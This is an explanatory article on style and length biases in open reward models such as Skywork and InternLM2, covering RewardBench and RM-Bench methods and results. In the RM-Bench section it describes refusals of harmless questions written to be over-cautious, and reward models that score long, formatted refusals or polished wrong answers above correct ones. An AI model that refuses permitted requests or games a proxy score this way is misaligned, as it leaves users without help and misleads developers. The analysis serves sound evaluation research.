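# Stylistic and length biases in top-ranked open reward models

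## What a reward model scores and what leaderboard accuracy leaves out

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use this score in place of a human judge's rating in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model called the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest score, without retraining the policy.

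Several companies and laboratories publish the weights of their reward models for anyone to use. Two of the best-known families, Skywork-Reward from the Chinese company Kunlun Tech and InternLM2-Reward from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ranked high on the main public leaderboard. Later audits found that their scores also vary with an answer's length, its formatting and how confident it sounds, even where none of this makes the answer more correct. A model can rank high despite these biases because of how training produces the score and what the leaderboard measures.

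### One number from a linear layer

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. Such a model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one, its hidden state, which encodes that token in the light of everything before it. To generate text, the model's final layer turns the last hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers discard that layer and put in a linear reward head, which is just a list of weights, one for each entry of the hidden state. Prompt and response go in together as one text. The network computes the hidden state at the last token, multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results:

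r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the last hidden state, w is the head's weights, and the sum r is the reward.

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed this recipe with two existing chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, giving each a randomly initialised head. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same kind of one-dimensional layer on top of the laboratory's own chat model. Every text ends with a special token, and the layer's output at that token is the score.

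Only a reward model's head is new, so the model keeps much of what its base model learned, and its scores don't depend only on the preferences in its training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

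### What the training loss pays for

Nobody can say what reward a good answer deserves in absolute terms, so developers collect preference pairs instead: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with a person or another model doing the choosing. The standard objective, the Bradley-Terry loss, takes its name from two authors who modelled paired comparisons in 1952. It treats the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that the first response wins:

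P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark for style bias, includes an example with real scores from the open model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scores 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false and lowers the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the false sentence raises its score to 4.66.

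Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference of 0.18 between 4.66 and 4.48 gives the longer wrong answer a probability of σ(0.18), or about 54.5%, of beating the short correct one. The correct sentence has a 50.2% probability of beating its one-word corruption. The extra clause adds 0.19 to the score, nineteen times as much as getting the physics right. One hand-picked example can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how score differences translate into probabilities.

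If this pair appeared in training with the correct answer marked as chosen, the loss would be −log(0.455), or about 0.79. With the labels reversed, it would be about 0.61. Training raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the rejected answer's, and the lower the probability the model gave the chosen answer, the stronger the adjustment.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A reward of 4.66 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparing rewards across different prompts is risky. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the model is trained on pairs of responses but scores them one at a time in use. The InternLM2 team added a penalty that keeps scores between −5 and 5, along with a factor that shrinks the loss on pairs the model already ranks correctly with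 confidence. Skywork used the plain loss and did not constrain the scale, so a one-point gap may not mean the same thing in the two families.

The formula also contains only the label and the two scores, with no term for quality. If the chosen response is the longer one in 60% of training pairs, a crude reward model that can detect only which response is longer minimizes its average loss by scoring the longer response higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. This lowers the loss from 0.693, the value for a model that scores every response the same, to 0.673. The reduction is small, but training will still move the model toward it.

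A real reward model also sees the content, and length would stop affecting the score if content explained the labels completely. In practice it doesn't, because checking a proof is harder than detecting headings, and because the labels are noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling on some older preference sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree with one another. Any cue that still helps predict the label after the network has extracted what it can about quality keeps some influence on the score.

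A more sophisticated loss function may not fix this, since it fits the same labels. In the 2024 Skywork paper, Liu and colleagues tried seven alternatives to the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the Gemma model and scored each on the RewardBench leaderboard's test set. The alternatives scored between 87.6 and 93.7, compared with 93.8 for Bradley-Terry. These results don't show which loss produces the least style-driven scores.

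### Accuracy, bias and the fuller answer

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not by how much, so the correct sentence about the cat, at 4.48 against 4.47, would count as much as a win by ten points.

Style bias is a change in reward caused by presentation (length, formatting, tone) while correctness and content stay fixed. Most of the difficulty in measuring it is keeping correctness and content fixed. A longer answer may show its working or include a warning the user needs, and numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. A reward model should score such answers higher, so a correlation between length and reward is weak evidence of bias by itself. To show a bias, an experimenter needs responses that differ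 only in presentation.

By this standard, the 0.19 difference between the two wrong answers in the cat example does not measure style alone, because the extra clause adds a little content. Scoring the longer wrong answer above the short correct one is a mistake whether the clause counts as style or content.

A reward model built to predict human preference can reasonably reward style, since many people like thorough, well-formatted answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that people weigh writing style, tone and level of detail differently even when a question has a right answer, and that a single reward model may not capture this variety. But these preferences justify letting style decide only between answers of similar merit, so a score in which style outweighs correctness is still biased.

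### The models and their ranks

InternLM2-Reward came out first, in 2024, in versions with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its developers trained it on up to 2.4 million preference pairs, which they did not publish. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 90.2 on RewardBench.

Kunlun released its first-generation Skywork reward models in September 2024, a 27-billion-parameter model based on Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama. It trained them on only about 80,000 preference pairs, all from public sources. In October 2024 they ranked first and seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard, with scores of 93.8 and 92.5.

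Then the RewardBench team told Kunlun that about 5,000 prompts in the training set might overlap with the test. Kunlun removed the matching pairs it had found in the suspect subset, retrained, and released the result as v0.2. The scores rose to 94.3 and 93.1, although they should have dropped if memorised test prompts had inflated the first ones. The developers guessed that the deleted pairs had expressed preferences at odds with those in RewardBench, but did not check this in detail. With further filtering, the team, which was at the top of the leaderboard, reached 96.8 and 95.5. It did not release those models, partly because it could not tell whether the scores reflected better reward signals or overfitting to the benchmark.

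The second generation, Skywork-Reward-V2, appeared in 2025 with eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Llama and on Alibaba's Qwen3. Kunlun trained seven on 26 million curated pairs. For the eighth, an experimental model, it added pairs recovered from the discarded data by swapping their labels. All eight use the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The standard 8-billion-parameter Llama version scores 96.4 on RewardBench, and the experimental one scores 97.8.

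Other groups built on Skywork's work almost immediately. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B share base models with the Skywork series, and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B reuses Skywork's preference data. By the time of the 2025 paper, the leaderboard listed 166 reward models, and Skywork models and their derivatives held most of the top positions.

### How RewardBench lets style give the answer away

RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models. Lambert and colleagues built it from 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A model scores the two responses separately and is correct if it gives the chosen one a higher score. The leaderboard score is the average of the section accuracies.

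Writing good pairs by hand takes a lot of work, so for much of the Chat section the team took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. In the easiest subset, GPT-4 Turbo supplied every chosen response and Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, supplied every rejected one. These responses differ in quality, but also in nearly everything else, including vocabulary, structure and polish. A scorer that knew nothing about the subject of any question but could recognise GPT-4 Turbo's style would get close to 100% on this subset. *RM-Bench*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, argues that such pairs can't distinguish a reward model that detects better answers from one that detects the style of better models.

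Reward models tend to favour length, so Lambert's team tried to keep chosen responses no longer than rejected ones. One subset pairs Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B because their answers average almost the same length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters. More than ten models still got over 90% of those pairs right, so length is probably not the main cue that gives away the chosen response. Models could still use formatting, tone and phrasing.

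In the maths half of the Reasoning section, a reward model could do well by telling human from machine prose, because people wrote the reference solutions and a GPT-4 variant generated the faulty ones. Those 447 pairs carry half the section's weight, or about an eighth of a four-section average. The paper warns of possible spurious correlations in the reasoning data. Style doesn't help with the coding pairs, where working and buggy code often differ by only a token or two.

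RewardBench also tests reward models on pairs where polish doesn't show which response is better. Its Chat Hard section includes adversarial pairs designed to fool AI judges. In one subset of 134 pairs, the rejected response is a fluent answer to a neighbouring question, so both responses look equally good. Starling-RM-34B, a leading model of early 2024, scored 96.9% on Chat and 31.3% on this subset, well below chance. Some of the drop may be a failure to follow the prompt, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the Chat score measured judgement of content. By October 2024, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had reached 91.4% on Chat Hard as a whole. It was the only model above 90%, and the benchmark had little room left to distinguish the best models.

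### What a higher rank bought elsewhere

In a 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues at Kunlun compared 31 top open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks, which cover human votes on chatbot answers, problems with checkable solutions, choosing the best of several responses, and resistance to being swayed by style. Across the whole range, RewardBench scores were positively correlated with scores on the newer benchmarks. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on the newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes got worse and sometimes stayed the same.

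The table shows some of the paper's figures. The right-hand column is the unweighted mean of six newer benchmarks: RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and the two halves of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). The last two rows are from the second-generation series the paper introduced.

| Model | RewardBench | Mean of six newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
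| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (v0.1) | 92.5 | 66.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 67.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 60.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.0 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B beats RM-Mistral-7B by 13.5 points on RewardBench but loses to it by two points on the newer tests. On RMB, a benchmark covering 49 kinds of everyday task, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 53.4 and RM-Mistral-7B scores 66.6. The v0.2 retraining of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model appeared to improve it on the leaderboard but lowered its score on other tests by more than a point. The smallest second-generation model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trails the 27-billion-parameter first-generation model by nine points on RewardBench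 but scores slightly higher on other tests.

Kunlun was promoting a new product, so it stood to benefit from showing that older models had stagnated. But its own 8-billion-parameter v0.2 model is among those that improved on RewardBench and got worse on other tests, which makes the result easier to believe. The comparison does not isolate style as the cause. Overfitting to RewardBench, or differences in the skills the tests measure, could produce the same pattern.

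The paper also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data, so the top 20 scores are far from independent. If the shared base model or data is biased toward some stylistic feature, most of the top-ranked models may well have the same bias, and agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

Evidence from policy training supports the same conclusion, although there is less of it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. In the RM-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between RewardBench accuracy and policy performance, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.51).

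*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built by some of the original team. It gives the reward model four responses instead of two and mostly uses prompts from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original, partly because guessing now yields 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the paper's table with 84.1.

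Ties, one of the new test's six sections, measures how a reward model scores equally good answers, which pairwise accuracy can't do. Its questions have many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" loses marks, and a policy trained on it would drift towards "red" for no good reason. The leading model scores 81.2 on Ties, above the 74.1 of its first-generation counterpart on the same Llama base but slightly below the 82.6 of the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. The smallest second-generation model scores 34.0, by Kunlun's own figures.

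## How RM-Bench separates correctness from style

In the Schrödinger's cat example, the reward model gave a short correct sentence 4.48, a short wrong one 4.47 and a longer wrong one 4.66. The example didn't include a longer version of the correct sentence, so it can't show whether the model would still score the correct sentence higher if both were long.

RM-Bench contains a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts, with both answers written in three styles. Evaluators can therefore compare correct and incorrect answers when the styles match, when the correct answer has the richer style, and when the incorrect one does.

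### Six answers to each prompt

The prompts cover four domains: chat (129 prompts), code (228), math (529) and safety (441). Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write both answers for nearly four-fifths of the prompts, whereas RewardBench often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's.

RM-Bench uses a different method to produce wrong answers in each domain. For chat, the team took factual questions from an existing benchmark, had GPT-4o answer them, and then had it insert an error into each answer. The prompt for inserting errors included 23 worked examples, such as giving the human knee a third cruciate ligament or listing Ubuntu, an operating system, as a web browser. Human annotators checked that the original answer was accurate and that the altered one contained the error, and the team dropped any question that failed either check.

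For math and code, the team sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem, so it did not need to insert errors deliberately. It compared final math answers with known solutions and ran code against unit tests. It then kept one correct answer and one incorrect answer per problem, and discarded problems that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.

The safety prompts come in two kinds. For 157 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the correct response is a helpful answer and the incorrect one is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be over-cautious. For 284 harmful requests, the correct response is GPT-4o's refusal and the incorrect one is a compliant answer from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the two responses in these pairs come from different models.

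The team then put each answer into three styles. GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers in markdown, the simple code for headings, bold type and lists, so the team used the original answers as the most elaborate style. GPT-4o removed the markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. The table gives the average length of the correct answers in tokens.

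| Domain | Concise | Detailed plain text | Detailed markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Math | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

"Concise" means very different things in these rows. A concise math answer is still long enough to include a derivation, while a concise chat answer is about a tenth as long as the markdown version.

### Nine comparisons and three accuracies

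A reward model scores each of the six answers once. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 in all. The table below shows the calculation for one prompt with invented scores. Each cell is the correct answer's reward minus the wrong answer's, so a positive number means the model ranked the pair correctly.

| | Wrong, concise (1.4) | Wrong, plain (2.7) | Wrong, markdown (3.0) |
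|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise (2.0)** | +0.6 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| **Correct, plain (3.1)** | +1.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| **Correct, markdown (3.6)** | +2.2 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

On the diagonal, where both answers have the same style, the model scores the correct answer higher in all three cells. Averaging these cells over all prompts gives normal accuracy. Averaging the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer has the richer style, gives easy accuracy, and averaging the three above it, where the wrong answer has the richer style, gives hard accuracy. This invented model scores 100% on easy and normal pairs and 33% on hard ones. It does reward correctness, but correctness adds only 0.4 to 0.6 to the reward, while moving from a concise answer to a markdown one adds 1.6.

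A model that ignored style would get about the same accuracy on all three kinds of pair. Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy, in percentage points, therefore summarizes how much style affects a model's choices. Liu and colleagues don't report this style gap as a separate metric, but readers can calculate it from the reported accuracies.

### What the 2024 models scored

The paper gives full results for 36 models, including chat models that can double as scorers. The table shows seven of them.

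| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 42.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 68.3 | 31.9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 67.1 | 40.3 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 | 56.2 |
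| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −11.9 |

The first-generation Skywork model had the best average and the best normal accuracy of the 36 models. On hard pairs it scored slightly below chance and tied for fifteenth place. Only ten models got more than half the hard pairs right. InternLM2-20B was one of them, by less than a point, but the smaller InternLM2 model was not. In a small experiment, policies trained with reward models that had higher hard accuracy in chat relied less on style.

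Skywork's results by domain don't match its overall 46.6%, which suggests that the model has almost no preference between a plain right answer and a polished wrong one.

| Domain | Skywork 8B: easy / normal / hard | InternLM2-20B: easy / normal / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 / 80.0 / 33.9 | 92.4 / 73.4 / 23.7 |
| Math | 87.6 / 65.9 / 28.4 | 64.9 / 68.2 / 67.4 |
| Code | 75.9 / 56.9 / 30.7 | 76.3 / 56.6 / 37.1 |
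| Safety, should answer | 96.4 / 93.4 / 89.6 | 94.7 / 78.3 / 53.5 |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9 / 98.8 / 97.2 | 98.8 / 98.5 / 95.4 |

Skywork got between 28% and 34% of hard pairs right in chat, math and code, so it picked the better-presented wrong answer about twice as often as the plainer right one. It got more than 90% right in safety, which raises its overall score, an equally weighted average of the four domains, to 46.6%.

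Safety is easier because a refusal and a compliant answer differ in nearly every sentence, while a wrong derivation may differ from a right one in a single step. But for harmless questions that sound alarming, InternLM2-20B scored a long, formatted refusal above a short, helpful answer almost half the time.

The InternLM2 model has a style gap of −2.5 points in math and 68.7 points in chat, so a single overall number describes it badly. This kind of style bias is a serious concern when the model is used for general chat, but little concern when it is used only to rank solutions to math problems.

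### Weighing style against correctness

Accuracies don't say directly how much a richer style is worth compared with being right. A rough calculation, which is illustrative and not part of the RM-Bench paper, can put the two on one scale. Take the reward difference between a correct and a wrong answer, and suppose it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Call its average m when the styles match. If a richer style adds t to the correct answer's advantage, and a plainer style subtracts t, then

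easy = Φ(m + t), normal = Φ(m), hard = Φ(m − t)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving the first and last equations gives

m = [Φ⁻¹(easy) + Φ⁻¹(hard)] / 2

t = [Φ⁻¹(easy) − Φ⁻¹(hard)] / 2

For Skywork, Φ⁻¹(0.890) is 1.23 and Φ⁻¹(0.466) is −0.09, so the correctness margin m is about 0.57 and the style margin t is about 0.66. The corresponding margins are about 0.48 and 0.46 for InternLM2-20B, and about 0.47 and 0.59 for InternLM2-7B. Style therefore weighed about as much as correctness in all three models. The two margins are equal when hard accuracy is 50%.

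Normal accuracy wasn't used in the calculation, so it can serve as a check. The formula predicts 71.6% for Skywork and 68.4% for InternLM2-20B, each about three points below the actual figures of 74.7% and 71.6%. One likely reason is that the reward margin varies less when both answers have the same style, so the same average margin puts the correct answer ahead more often. Estimating m from normal accuracy alone raises it to 0.67 and 0.57, which still leaves correctness and style roughly equal.

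The near-tie is partly a product of pooling the domains. The same calculation within each domain gives Skywork these margins:

| Domain | Correctness margin m | Style margin t |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Math | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Code | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Safety, should answer | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| Safety, should refuse | 2.11 | 0.20 |

Style has 1.7 times the effect of correctness in chat, about 3 times in math, and about 6 times in code. The code ratio is unstable because its denominator, m, is close to zero. Each row uses the spread of rewards in its own domain as the unit, so the ratio within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

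Ranking models by average accuracy does little to penalise style bias, because the bias raises easy accuracy and lowers hard accuracy, and the two effects largely cancel. If Skywork kept its m of 0.57 but lost all sensitivity to style, the formula would give it 71.6% accuracy on every kind of pair. Its hard accuracy would rise by 25 points, but its average would rise by only 1.5.

### High hard accuracy from the opposite bias

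A model can score well on hard pairs by favouring plain answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model from the Korean company Upstage, scored 69.4% on hard pairs, far above Skywork, but only 57.5% on easy ones. It chose correctly more often when the right answer was the plainer one, so on balance it favoured plain answers. In math it got 60.0% of hard pairs right but only 52.3% of same-style pairs, barely better than guessing, so its advantage on hard pairs can't come from better mathematical judgement.

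SOLAR is a language model that its developers trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Evaluators score a response by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the model it started from. DPO does not by itself make a model favour short responses, though. Liu and colleagues also tested two 13-billion-parameter DPO models built from the same starting model, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. One scored 53.6% on easy pairs and 69.6% on hard ones, and the other scored 86.7% and 25.4%.

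Researchers can produce the same reversal on purpose by reweighting the training data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's public preference data. It scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 42.0% on hard ones. They then retrained it with less weight on training pairs whose chosen response was longer and more weight on pairs whose rejected response was longer. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on hard pairs but fell to 46.3% on easy ones.

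This version greatly improved hard accuracy, but its style gap went from 45.6 points to −25.7, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues built it as a comparison for their own, subtler method and ran it once, so the exact figures matter less than the direction. Anyone who reports an improvement in hard accuracy should also report easy and normal accuracy.

Low accuracy on hard pairs is also ambiguous, since a model can fail them because style sways it or because it can't detect the error. Two reward models from the Tulu series both scored 45.4% on hard pairs. The first, with 70 billion parameters, scored 78.3% on easy pairs and 64.8% on normal ones. The second, with 13 billion, scored 61.5% and 55.5%, not much better than guessing. By the margin calculation, the larger model has more than twice the smaller one's style margin (0.45 against 0.20) but nearly four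 times its correctness margin (0.33 against 0.09).

The smaller Tulu model's modest overall style gap of 16.1 points is misleading. In chat, the model scored 74.5% on easy pairs and 15.9% on hard ones, which shows a strong preference for rich style. In math, the order flipped, with 32.1% on easy pairs and 63.6% on hard ones. These opposite biases partly cancel in the overall figure, so a small overall gap is reassuring only if the gap is also small in each domain.

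Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, which makes it easier to check whether the model detects errors. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores, right and wrong answers formed separate groups only in safety. In math and code, their correctness scores overlapped heavily. A separate score for length doesn't help much if the correctness score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

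### What the rewrites change besides style

RM-Bench varies length and markdown but includes no short markdown answers. Its markdown answers are also longer than its plain-text ones, and in safety they are more than twice as long (385 tokens against 172). A reward model would therefore show a style gap if it scored longer answers higher regardless of formatting, or if it scored markdown higher regardless of length.

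The way the comparisons combine makes this worse, because the plain-text scores cancel out when the average reward difference over the three hard cells is subtracted from the average over the three easy cells. In the invented example above, the averages are 1.6 for the easy cells and −0.53 for the hard cells. Half the difference between them is 1.07, which is two-thirds of the 1.6 points that separate a markdown answer from a concise one.

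The style gap uses accuracies instead of average rewards, so the cancellation is only approximate, but the gap still mostly reflects the full change from concise to markdown. An evaluator who wants to know which feature is responsible has to look at the individual cells, and even then the extra length of the markdown answers makes it hard to tell.

Answers with the same style label don't always match in length. In chat, the wrong detailed answers are about 16% longer than the right ones, at 406 tokens against 351 in plain text and 489 against 423 in markdown. A model that prefers longer answers therefore also loses a little normal accuracy in chat, so that measure is not completely free of style.

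A harder problem is that GPT-4o sometimes changed the content when it was supposed to change only the style. In the full benchmark entry for Schrödinger's cat, the correct markdown answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison. The plain-text version should differ only in formatting, but it omits the apparatus and gives only who devised the experiment, when, and what it illustrates. A reader who wanted to know how the experiment works would have good reason to prefer the markdown version for its content.

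The rewrites can also make an error easier to spot. One coding prompt requires a function that rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14. The concise version just contains the faulty code, but the two longer versions also falsely state that Python's rounding meets the requirement. A reward model that picks one of these longer versions over a plain correct answer has missed both the faulty code and the false statement.

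RM-Bench also leaves out many features that could affect a reward model's scores. Liu and colleagues noticed that one Tulu model strongly preferred code with no explanation around it, and they suspect stock phrases such as "think step by step" may raise scores too. A model with no style gap on RM-Bench could still have either bias.

### Whether the "correct" answer is the better one

RM-Bench counts a response as better if it is correct, which is a narrow standard for open-ended chat. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested how reliable the official labels are. They gave items from seven benchmarks to 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, most of them general language models acting as judges, and estimated each model's overall ability. An item looks suspicious if stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to reject its official answer,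 because stronger models should do better on a sound item, even a difficult one.

Their method flagged about 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, compared with 13% of the normal chat pairs and 15% of the easy ones. It flagged around 12% of hard code pairs, 5% of hard safety pairs and 3% of hard math pairs. Many of the chat problems come from shortening the correct answer until it is no longer useful. One prompt asks how to make escargot. The official winner summarises the recipe in a single sentence, while the official loser gives ingredients, measurements and an oven temperature. Another prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, and the winning response restates the task without giving any code.

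Land and Bikel found 27 items across all seven benchmarks on which every general language model disagreed with the official label. Fifteen were hard chat pairs from RM-Bench, and Land and Bikel considered all fifteen mislabelled after inspecting them.

This method could mistake fair tests of style bias for labelling errors, because strong language models may all favour detailed answers. To estimate how often the flags were right, Land and Bikel used another language model, GPT-5.4, which may have the same bias. It classed 81% of flagged items across the seven benchmarks as mislabelled or a matter of opinion, against 3% of the rest. Land and Bikel also read the most strongly flagged items themselves, and it is hard to defend a recipe with no quantities as the better answer. The true rate of bad labels in hard chat may be lower than 32%, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

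Bad labels can't account for all of Skywork's low accuracy on hard chat pairs. If every flagged label were wrong and Skywork chose the better response in each of those pairs, the 33.9% of pairs it gets right under the official labels would all be among the 68% that weren't flagged. Its accuracy on those unflagged pairs would then be about 50%, still 30 points below its accuracy when the styles match.

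Math provides better evidence of style bias than chat because a known solution determines which answer is correct, the concise answers still include the steps, and few of the labels look wrong. Skywork's hard accuracy was 28.4% in math, lower than in any other domain.

RM-Bench scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because they don't all seem to come from the same test. The text of the RM-Bench paper mentions 183 chat prompts, but its statistics table lists 129, which is the count used in the total of 1,327. The published chat percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 549, or three comparisons for each of 183 prompts, so the 2024 chat results probably come from the larger set.

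Liu and colleagues at Kunlun evaluated InternLM2-20B in 2025 and got 79.4% on easy pairs, 74.2% on normal ones and 62.8% on hard ones. Their hard figure is 12 points above the original, a gap that the chat prompts alone can't plausibly explain. Kunlun also reported 86.5% on hard pairs for its own second-generation 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but Land and Bikel found that this model agrees with the flagged labels on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for comparable models.

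## Newer models and newer tests of style bias

Kunlun's second-generation reward models, released in 2025, made large gains on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the richer style. The best standard model gets 86.5% of them right, and an experimental version gets 93.5%. It is less clear how much style bias remains, because newer tests rank the same models differently.

### Second-generation scores on RM-Bench

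The table gives the accuracies that Liu and colleagues at Kunlun report, with their 27-billion-parameter first-generation model as a baseline. The last two columns give the correctness margin m and the style margin t from the earlier calculation.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
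| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 33.3 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| V2-Qwen3-4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 24.2 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 33.5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 23.7 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
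| V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (experimental) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 | 1.75 | 0.23 |

Every second-generation model, even the one with 0.6 billion parameters, beats the old 27-billion-parameter model on all three accuracies. As models in the Qwen3 family grow, hard accuracy rises by 15 points, while easy accuracy stays between 90% and 93%.

The style gap can shrink even if a model rewards markdown as much as before, because better recognition of correct answers pushes both easy and hard accuracy towards 100%. From the old Gemma model to the standard 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correctness margin nearly triples and the style margin falls by 45%. With the old style margin of 0.71 and the new correctness margin of 1.49, the formula gives a gap of about 20 points, so better recognition of correct answers could by itself have closed more than half of the original gap. The smallest model keeps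 most of the old style margin.

### Different averages behind the same benchmark

Published RM-Bench scores for the same model can differ by more than ten points. In the RM-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues give InternLM2-7B a hard accuracy of 45.1%. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on editing reward models to weaken style biases, gives the unedited model 58.25%. That paper's breakdown by domain explains most of the difference.

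| Hard accuracy | Prompts | InternLM2-7B | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 19.1 | 31.5 |
| Code | 228 | 24.9 | 55.3 |
| Math | 529 | 66.8 | 49.0 |
| Safety | 441 | 76.7 | 83.9 |
| Mean of the four domains | | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| Mean over all prompts | 1,327 | 58.3 | 60.0 |

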